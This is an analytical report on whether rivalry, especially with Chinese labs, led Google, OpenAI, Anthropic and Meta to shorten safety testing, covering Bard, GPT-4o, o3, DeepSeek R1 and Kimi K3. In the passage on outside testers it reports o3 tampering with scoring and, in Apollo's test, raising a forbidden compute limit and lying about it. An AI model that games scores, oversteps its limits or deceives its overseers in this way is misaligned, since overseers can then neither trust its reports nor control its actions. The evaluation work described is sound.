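Google reduced its reviewers' authority. Workers responsible for the safety and ethics of new products told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Their formal powers had always been limited, because most products didn't need an ethics review. In 2020, however, management itself had kept Meena from the public over safety and fairness concerns. After ChatGPT's release, management no longer supported recommendations against launching.

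Gennai's remarks about fairness scores also suggest a lower standard. They were advice given in a meeting, and Bloomberg doesn't report what Bard scored.

Reviewers plausibly had less time, but the reduction is hard to measure. The green lane was meant to shorten reviews, and employees complained that the pace left too little time to study potential harms. The Information reported after the launch that managers urged staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter now took a week. But these figures describe legal checks and product work. Neither Bloomberg nor the *New York Times* reports how many days Bard's risk reviewers had, or how many they would have had a year earlier.

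Google's responsible AI team lost at least three people in January 2023, including its head of governance. Google and its parent company were cutting about 12,000 jobs at the time, and Bloomberg's investigation doesn't link the three departures to the race with OpenAI. Several of the investigation's other complaints concern earlier events, such as the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021.

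Much of the best-known criticism of Bard concerns quality, and a chatbot can be cringe-worthy or bad at facts even if nobody skipped a safety check. The answers about planes and diving are more serious because people might act on them. But testers found these faults before the launch, so Google did test Bard and released it knowing the results. Some employees thought the company had done enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google also took almost four months to follow ChatGPT, and opened Bard to only some users at first.

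### Whether a Chinese lab influenced these launches

Bloomberg's investigation of Google names OpenAI and Microsoft as competitors, but no Chinese lab. The *New York Times* investigation also attributes the haste at Google and Microsoft to ChatGPT's success. Roose mentions the Chinese search company Baidu, but only as one of the companies preparing to follow ChatGPT.

One American executive, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, did name Chinese competitors at the time. In April 2023 he said that three groups were "at the absolute forefront": OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation. *Microsoft President* (Li, 2023) quotes him as saying that the gap between them was nearly always a matter of months. At the Munich Security Conference, he described Microsoft as in a constant race with the Beijing academy and companies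 like Baidu, according to GZERO Media, which hosted the conversation in partnership with Microsoft. Smith may well have believed this, but he made both statements in public, the Munich one to a security audience, and he didn't connect any Chinese lab to the date of a launch. In the published parts of his internal email, Schillace wrote about which company would be first with a product and didn't mention China.

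Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and promised a wide release within weeks. It opened Bard on 21 March, five days after Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. Because Google had already promised the release, the order of these launches is weak evidence that Baidu hurried Google.

| Chatbot | Company | What existed before ChatGPT | Public debut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Underlying model, trained by early 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
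| New Bing | Microsoft | Preview of OpenAI's newest model, summer 2022 | 7 February 2023 |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | Not reported | 16 March 2023, by invitation |
| Bard | Google | Meena, 2020 | 21 March 2023, to some users |
| Claude | Anthropic | First version, spring or summer 2022 | March 2023 |

The influence ran from the United States to China. Chinese companies were racing to develop an equivalent of ChatGPT, AP (2023) reported from the launch of Ernie Bot. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and the company's shares fell 10% before recovering. Li admitted the product wasn't perfect but said Baidu was releasing it because of market demand, according to Semafor. Google had given almost the same reason for releasing Bard. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* called Ernie China's closest answer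 to ChatGPT so far, and found that it had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors and avoided political questions.

Baidu presented its chatbot three and a half months after OpenAI did, but it was further behind in capability, since Chinese labs took more than a year to surpass GPT-4. A few extra weeks of review at Google would hardly have let a Chinese lab take the lead.

### Whether Anthropic's restraint slowed anyone

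Amodei has said that he held Claude back to avoid setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He gave this explanation on a podcast in February 2026, as NDTV reported, and a similar one to Perrigo in 2024. Anthropic gave a slightly different explanation in a March 2023 statement, saying that it had put safety research ahead of a public launch and was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In the same passage, Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, which is consistent with Amodei's explanation.

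Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Costly behaviour is better evidence of a motive than a speech, but nobody can know what Anthropic would have earned. ChatGPT suffered frequent outages as it ran short of computing power, and Anthropic, then a company of 50 people, might have struggled to serve a tenth as many users.

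Amodei claims a modest benefit, that the world "gained a few months", and the dates are consistent with this. If Claude had come out when Perrigo says it was finished, and had caused as much excitement as ChatGPT, the rush would have started about three months sooner. Google's behaviour also supports the idea that a public launch triggered the rush. It had owned comparable technology since 2020 but did not hurry until millions of people were using ChatGPT.

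But it was hard to predict which chatbots would succeed, and an early Claude might have gone almost unnoticed. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Even at OpenAI, the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and ChatGPT had a million within five days.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back also did not slow OpenAI. If *The Atlantic* is right, OpenAI hurried partly because it feared a launch that Anthropic had decided against. Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In those terms, Anthropic cooperated and OpenAI did not. OpenAI had no promise from Anthropic to rely on, and with Claude off the market it stood to gain even more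 by going first.

After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic saw little reason to keep waiting. Amodei recalled on the podcast that he thought the arms race had begun, and so "now we can release our model". Claude went on sale in March 2023, the month Google opened Bard. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have postponed the start of the race by a few months, but there is no sign that it made any competitor slower or more careful afterwards.

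## Shortened safety tests at OpenAI, from GPT-4o to o3

Testers worked on GPT-4 for about six months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI later fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk into a single week. By the spring of 2025, some people testing newer OpenAI models had only days, which they contrasted with the time given for GPT-4.

These periods measure different things. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release. The week for GPT-4o covers one set of tests, and OpenAI had already tested an earlier version of the model. For o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, some testers had less than a week, while METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, had 15 days.

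| Model and release | Reported testing time | Who tested, and for what | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | People who later spoke to the *Financial Times*; dangerous abilities | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's preparedness team and hired evaluators; catastrophic risks | New model, after tests of an earlier version |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | A week at most | METR; autonomous abilities | Earlier version |
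| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some | OpenAI staff and outside testers; misuse and other harms | Often intermediate versions |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days | METR; autonomous abilities | Earlier versions |

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its new safety framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Testers check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

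*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The article cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

The most detailed account comes from a representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously but defended the company. In April, he realised time would be tight and agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model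 was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews test results and advises the leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. The tests then took one week. The representative thought that was enough but admitted the timing had been "squeezed", and said the team had resolved not to do it again.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. Neither side disputes that testing took a week, only whether that was enough. Nobody in the article names a test that OpenAI skipped, and employees expected the model to pass. But OpenAI gave up the time to react to an unexpected result. Under the fallback plan, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but apparently not the launch date.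 In September 2026, OpenAI instead called off a launch altogether, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

The *Post* attributed the deadline to OpenAI's leaders and named no rival. The date suggests Google was a factor, because OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. But OpenAI may have chosen that day to upstage Google with a model that would have been ready that month anyway. If so, competition with Google moved the launch by only a few days, while a longer round of testing might have needed months. OpenAI's haste also predated the conference. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

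### What plaintiffs allege about Google

The claim that Google caused the rush comes from a lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that Altman moved up the GPT-4o deadline to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

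Two complaints from June 2026 make nearly the same accusation without identifying the competitor. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman faced competition from "other AI companies", feared that OpenAI was falling behind, and personally overruled his safety team. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has almost identical wording.

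A complaint sets out only what plaintiffs hope to prove. Both of the 2026 complaints quote the remark about the launch party that the *Post* had published two years earlier, so they add little independent evidence about the week of compressed testing. They newly allege that Altman overruled the safety team, and the Raine family newly alleges that he moved the deadline because of Google. An internal schedule showing the original date would largely settle the claim about Google, and plaintiffs can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce one.

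The compressed tests that the *Post* described were for catastrophes such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Another month of those tests would not necessarily have shown how GPT-4o behaves over weeks of conversation with a suicidal teenager, as in the Raine case. A different complaint by the family's lawyers is more relevant. According to Time, OpenAI changed its guidance for the model shortly before the launch, so that in conversations about self-harm the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI could have made that decision about the model's intended behaviour on any schedule.

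### Days for o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut testing from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They complained of having less time and fewer resources. With GPT-4, they said, testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. If o3 had capabilities that were as hard to find, a tester with a few days would probably have missed them.

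Their second complaint was about how thoroughly OpenAI had tested its models. The company had promised to check for potential misuse by building customised versions of its models, for instance by training one further on specialised biological data. A model may do badly on a dangerous task only because it lacks training that a capable attacker could supply. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the finding that OpenAI had built such versions only of older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier in the year, OpenAI gave results from a customised version only for GPT-4o.

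OpenAI did some of this work for o3. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the company trained a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and tested what it knew about biological threats. This training removes one obstacle to measuring the model's abilities, but it doesn't teach the model more biology.

The sources' third complaint was that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, the intermediate versions a lab saves during training, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The system card partly supports each side. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR's evaluation used earlier checkpoints. OpenAI ran its own automated tests throughout training and a final round on the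 launch candidates.

Some people had known o3 for much longer than a few days. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 and opened public safety testing at the same time, for which Mowshowitz thanked the company in *o3 oh my*. OpenAI first planned to launch o3 in early 2025, then decided to build its abilities into GPT-5, and on 4 April Altman announced that o3 would come out separately in "a couple of weeks", according to the Longterm Wiki. It came out 12 days later. That late reversal may explain why some testers had so little notice. Altman said GPT-5 was delayed because OpenAI saw a chance to make it much better and had difficulty combining its parts, so the known schedule changes don't show that a rival led OpenAI to release o3 sooner.

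### Meta, Google and xAI, or DeepSeek

Accounts of the *Financial Times* report disagree about which competitors worried OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* lists the same three companies.

Three other outlets mention DeepSeek, but none clearly attributes the point to the *Financial Times*. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the shorter tests to the newspaper, then mentions "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek" in its own background sentence. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* credits the newspaper with the claim that OpenAI wanted to protect its lead, and adds DeepSeek in the next sentence as an example of the competition. TechBriefly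 comes closest to blaming DeepSeek. It links the rush to OpenAI's desire to stay competitive as open-weight models like DeepSeek's gain ground, but doesn't say who made that link.

The American names therefore very probably come from the original report, and the other outlets probably added DeepSeek as context. DeepSeek was an obvious name to add in April 2025, since its R1 model was three months old and Altman had publicly responded to it by promising to bring some releases forward. DeepSeek could therefore plausibly have influenced OpenAI that spring, but this isn't evidence that the eight sources blamed it for the shortened tests.

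The evidence that OpenAI was racing Meta, Google and xAI in particular is also thin. The phrase "competitors like" introduces them as examples, and none of these accounts connects a launch by any of the three to o3's release date. Windows Central quotes a person involved in testing o3 who called the haste "reckless" and gave a different reason for it: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Demand and competition probably worked together, because a customer who wants a better model soon can buy it from whichever company has one. If demand was the whole explanation, though, OpenAI was hurrying without racing anyone.

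### The outside testers' complaints

METR publicly complained that it had evaluated o3 "over only three weeks" and wrote that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal more abilities or risks. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes the passage. OpenAI gives the figure as 15 days, which matches three weeks if it counted working days.

METR needs time to test a model because the model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a badly configured tool. Testers have to read the failures, fix what they can and run the task again. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had tried o3 only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected better performance with more effort from testers. A short evaluation is therefore likely to underestimate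 a model's abilities, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating them.

Even so, the outside testers found a good deal. METR estimated that o3 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised it to 500 and later lied about this to a system administrator. OpenAI published these results with the launch. METR did not think its results pointed to significant catastrophic risk, and Apollo thought catastrophic harm from such scheming was unlikely.

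It is less clear that METR's testing time was shrinking. *TechCrunch* initially suggested that METR had less time with o3 than with earlier models, but later corrected the story to say that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* is a reworded copy of the story. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before that model's release in February 2025, and had longer access to o3 two months later.

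METR's access improved again that summer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the group's evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Neither of these requires months, which suggests that a test's length is an incomplete measure of its quality.

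But testers were short of time again in 2026. Some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks before a release, according to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". This gives outside testers a reason to complain less, and their published remarks may understate the problem.

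### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, which also allows the company to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

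The argument about automation is partly reasonable. Computers can put thousands of prepared questions to a new version overnight. If the scores barely differ from those of an earlier checkpoint, staff have some reason to think their slower work on that checkpoint still applies. A six-month review in 2023 may also have included work that later teams didn't have to repeat, such as designing the tests.

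Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for, and it does not resolve borderline results like those OpenAI reported for o3 in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It also warned that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or more training could bring out further abilities. More testing is most useful when a model scores just below a threshold on tests that tend to underestimate it, as o3 did in biology by OpenAI's own description.

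### Late documents, and a count of the rivals blamed

Outsiders can check whether a lab has published a safety document more easily than they can check how long it tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, only weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because it didn't regard the model as a frontier one, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one in July. These cases show that labs were willing to launch models before telling the public about their tests, but not how much testing they did, since a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up. A missing document also doesn't show which competitor, if any, the company had in mind.

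Fewer accounts give a reason for shortened tests. In the table, each original account counts once, however many outlets repeated it, and the two near-identical complaints of 2026 count as one.

| Account | Model | Who makes the claim | Rival blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, July 2024 | GPT-4o | Anonymous insiders | None; a date set by leaders |
| *Financial Times*, April 2025, as The Decoder retells it | o3 | Anonymous staff and testers | Meta, Google and xAI |
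| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | GPT-4o | Plaintiffs and their lawyer | Google |
| Carrier and Lines lawsuits, June 2026 | GPT-4o | Plaintiffs | "Other AI companies" |
| Axios, July 2026 | Several | Outside testers | None by name |

Two of the five accounts name domestic rivals, and the other three name no particular company. None names a foreign rival. Axios writes that American frontier companies were racing to get models to market, which suggests domestic competition but doesn't identify a rival.

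Five accounts are too few for a percentage to mean much, and they aren't independent. Three concern the same week of testing in 2024, and the later lawsuits draw on the earlier reporting. Four concern OpenAI, whose current and former employees have talked to reporters unusually often, so the count is weak evidence about Google or xAI and no evidence about Chinese labs. Testers may also not know why managers gave them so little time. Of the five retellings of the *Financial Times* story that name a competitor, three mention DeepSeek and two mention the American companies, so anyone who counted articles instead of original accounts would find that most name a Chinese rival.

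## How American labs responded to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If any Chinese releases changed an American lab's schedule, the most likely are DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models surprised American executives and shook share prices. In the months that followed, American labs changed their prices, a product feature and their plans for open-weight models. There is much less evidence that they shortened any safety tests.

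### What DeepSeek R1 showed

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and Taboga finds that the two performed about equally well on mathematics and science tests. R1 was open-weight and cost less than a twentieth as much per token as o1-preview.

DeepSeek's reported training costs caused more alarm. The company said that training V3, the base model for R1, cost $5.6 million, while Stanford's AI Index had estimated $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and thezvi complains that people compared it with the entire budgets of American labs. Investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips than they had planned to buy. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

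### OpenAI's promise to "pull up some releases"

On 27 January, Altman called R1 "impressive" and promised "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*. He also wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Taken literally, this means a foreign rival had changed OpenAI's release dates.

OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January. When Altman previewed it on 20 December, he said it would launch around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he thanked the outside safety testers, announced that OpenAI had finalised a version, and said it would ship in about two weeks. o3-mini therefore arrived on schedule, and R1 can't have shortened the outside testing, which had apparently ended before R1's release.

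| OpenAI release | Plan announced before R1 | Date released | Sign that R1 changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Around the end of January | 31 January 2025 | None; on schedule |
| Deep research | No public date | 2 February 2025 | Possible, but no earlier date to compare |
| Fuller display of o3-mini's reasoning | None; OpenAI hid o1's reasoning | 6 February 2025 | Altman credited R1 |
| GPT-4.5 | No public date | 27 February 2025 | Possible, but no earlier date to compare |
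| o3 | Early 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None; later than planned |

Deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report, is a better candidate for a release that OpenAI brought forward. But Google had launched a tool with the same name in December, so competition with a domestic rival is at least as plausible a reason for hurrying as competition with DeepSeek. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first customers got the tool. This delay is the closest thing to a lapse in safety work in the weeks after R1, but OpenAI said it had done its safety testing before the launch, and no evidence links the delay to DeepSeek.

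R1's clearest effect was that OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning. DeepSeek's free app displayed R1's reasoning, while OpenAI had hidden its own models', partly so that competitors could not train on it. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, Altman promised to show more and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI did so a week later. thezvi writes that R1 forced other labs to reveal their models' reasoning and to accelerate various releases. OpenAI's record supports the first claim much better than the second.

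The public record contains no OpenAI model that came out before its announced date because of R1. Altman may still have moved up a release that OpenAI had never announced, which only an internal schedule would show. But he also had reason to sound energetic that week, since investors were asking whether OpenAI's spending made sense.

### The open-weight model that OpenAI delayed

In the same Reddit session, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also said not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was "not our current highest priority", two qualifications people often omit when quoting him. He also expected OpenAI to keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

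Two months later, on 31 March, he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports several explanations from industry insiders besides the obvious one, DeepSeek. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He said that banks and manufacturers wanted models they could run on their own machines, and that OpenAI had none to offer them.

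Rao also thought that OpenAI would have to take on Meta, whose Llama models were the leading open-weight family in the West. Altman seemed to have Meta in mind too when he joked that OpenAI would not do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, as Llama's licence does. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead presented open models as a way for American-led "democratic AI" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's AI. Altman had already proposed an open model to his board in 2022 to pre-empt Stability AI, so DeepSeek's R1 probably made an existing idea more urgent.

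OpenAI then postponed the model twice. In June, Altman moved it from early summer to later in the summer, saying that his researchers had done something unexpected. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it indefinitely, explaining that OpenAI could not recall the weights after release. He wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (quoted in a news story reposted by awesomecapital, 2025, in *OpenAI CEO*).

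Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day of OpenAI's second postponement. A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI wanted to improve its own model before the two were compared. OpenAI did, however, report unusually demanding safety work when it released the models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August. Of OpenAI's products, these owed the most to Chinese competition. Its staff had given a customised version further training in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" risk level. This was the kind of test that the *Financial Times*' sources had found missing for newer models in April.

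OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the biological abilities of open-weight models already available, including Chinese ones. On most tests, at least one existing model came close to gpt-oss. Earlier Chinese releases therefore made it easier for OpenAI to argue that publishing the weights would add little danger, though they didn't reduce the testing.

### Meta's war rooms and Llama 4

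Meta had more to lose from R1 than OpenAI did, because DeepSeek was giving away a better model than Meta was. The Information reported in late January 2025 that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, the third was to find out which data it had used, and the fourth was to consider how Meta could redesign Llama in response. The report relied on anonymous employees, but the specific assignments it described make it more credible.

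Meta had been developing the next generation, Llama 4, for months. In early April, Reuters relayed another report by The Information that Meta had postponed the model at least twice, partly because it did poorly at reasoning and mathematics. Meta was also reportedly worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at spoken conversation. According to the same report, at least one version was expected to use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model for each token and that DeepSeek had used to save computing power.

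Goldman expected Llama 4 at the end of April, and Meta released the first versions on April 5. Outsiders had only a rough idea of the date, so the earlier release does not necessarily mean Meta rushed. The reporting suggests that R1 raised the standard Meta had to meet and influenced its engineering, which would tend to delay a model. These accounts name both a foreign and a domestic rival, and none describes Meta dropping a safety test.

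### Anthropic's argument for export controls

Anthropic responded to R1 by arguing that the United States should slow China down. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, described V3 as an expected step in a long fall in costs rather than "a unique breakthrough", and said American labs would be able to make the same savings. He argued that DeepSeek's success made it more important to limit sales of advanced chips to China, since a lab that used chips efficiently would gain even more from having many of them.

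Export controls would protect Anthropic's lead without requiring it to launch anything sooner, and if they worked, they would give American labs more time for testing. But Anthropic would profit from a weaker competitor, and the essay does not prove that R1 had no effect on Anthropic's engineers. Four weeks after R1 shook the stock market, the company launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended reasoning mode, and let users read the reasoning. Anthropic had not previously announced a launch date, so R1's effect on that launch is unknown.

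### The models between R1 and K3

thezvi lists ten releases between R1 and K3 that might have caused a similar panic, including three updates from DeepSeek in 2025 and its V4 in April 2026. In his judgement, none fundamentally changed the game. V4 cost only $0.87 per million output tokens and could run on chips made by Huawei, but it shocked markets less than R1 had, according to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. Neither writer describes an American lab changing a launch because of V4.

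These models had a slower effect, as customers began to use them for routine work. By mid-July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) shows that none was Moonshot's. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic almost tripled in those six months, but traffic to other models grew much faster.

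### Kimi K3 as a different kind of shock

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Gordon writes that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months. Musk had suggested one would arrive in early 2027. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though developers preferred K3 to both in blind tests of website design and similar coding.

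Share indices fell about as much after K3 as after R1, with the S&P 500 losing 1.5% both times. But Nvidia fell only 4.6% after K3, while MiniMax, one of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, fell 17%. Contracts that let traders bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%, respectively. Taboga's explanation is that R1 suggested AI could be made with far fewer chips, whereas K3 added one more supplier at roughly existing prices. He cautions that other news was moving markets on the same days and that the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts were thinly traded.

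K3 also saved less money than its price per token suggested, because it used so many tokens. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 on K3, compared with $3,443 on Sol and $5,631 on Fable 5. K3 was the slowest of the six models that Taboga compares.

### Price cuts in July 2026

Two weeks after K3's launch, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Both had been on sale for only three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch.

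| Model | Input price, before and after 30 July | Output price, before and after 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5, unchanged | $30, unchanged |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50, then $2 | $15, then $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About $1, then $0.20 | About $6, then $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 |

*Prices in US dollars per million tokens. The earlier prices of Terra and Luna follow from the size of the cuts.*

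OpenAI left the price of Sol, its closest model to K3 in ability, unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* points out that OpenAI's largest cut brought Luna's price close to DeepSeek V4's. If OpenAI was responding to Chinese competition, it was more likely responding to the cheap models customers had been adopting for months than to K3.

OpenAI attributes the price cuts to efficiency in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, those gains would lower costs by about 30%. The rest of Luna's price cut may come from the years of other improvements that OpenAI also credits, or from OpenAI accepting a smaller profit.

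The only competing model OpenAI mentions in the announcement is Anthropic's Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), however, emphasises customers switching to Chinese models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* adds that Microsoft was promoting its own models as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's. Chinese labs very likely contributed to the price cuts, but American competitors were also pushing prices down.

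Price competition can slow a lab down. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" after K3 appeared. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the reasoning is that good free models reduce what closed labs can charge, which leaves them with less profit to build the next model and makes investors less willing to fund them. Interconnects accepts this reasoning but does not expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. A foreign rival could thus increase the pressure on an American lab to launch while reducing the money it has for its next training run.

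### Claude Opus 5, eight days later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it immediately ranked first in the Artificial Analysis ranking, which combines many tests. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model cost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic advertised it as nearly matching Fable 5's intelligence at half the price. Google also released Gemini 3.6 Flash.

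Anthropic must have been preparing Opus 5 before K3 came out. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* reports that an unannounced Anthropic model briefly appeared in the menu of the coding tool Cursor on 8 July, more than a week before K3's release. Identifying that model as Opus 5 was a guess, but the day after K3's launch, Axios reported that Anthropic was already building Opus 5 and OpenAI was building GPT-6.

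Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga finds the sequence of releases consistent with this but knows of no public evidence for it. If Anthropic did hold Opus 5 back, K3 may have determined the launch day without cutting testing short, since the testers would already have finished. Anthropic also had a domestic reason to launch in July, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 a week before K3.

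### The argument over open weights

Within days, K3 changed what American companies said in public. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both labs warning Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia and others published a letter urging the government not to restrict such models. OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to K3's debut. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, though, and neither opened its leading models.

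Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that he had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would mainly protect companies like his own. He wanted tighter controls on chips, as he had after R1. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, including Chinese ones, and action against large-scale distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs.

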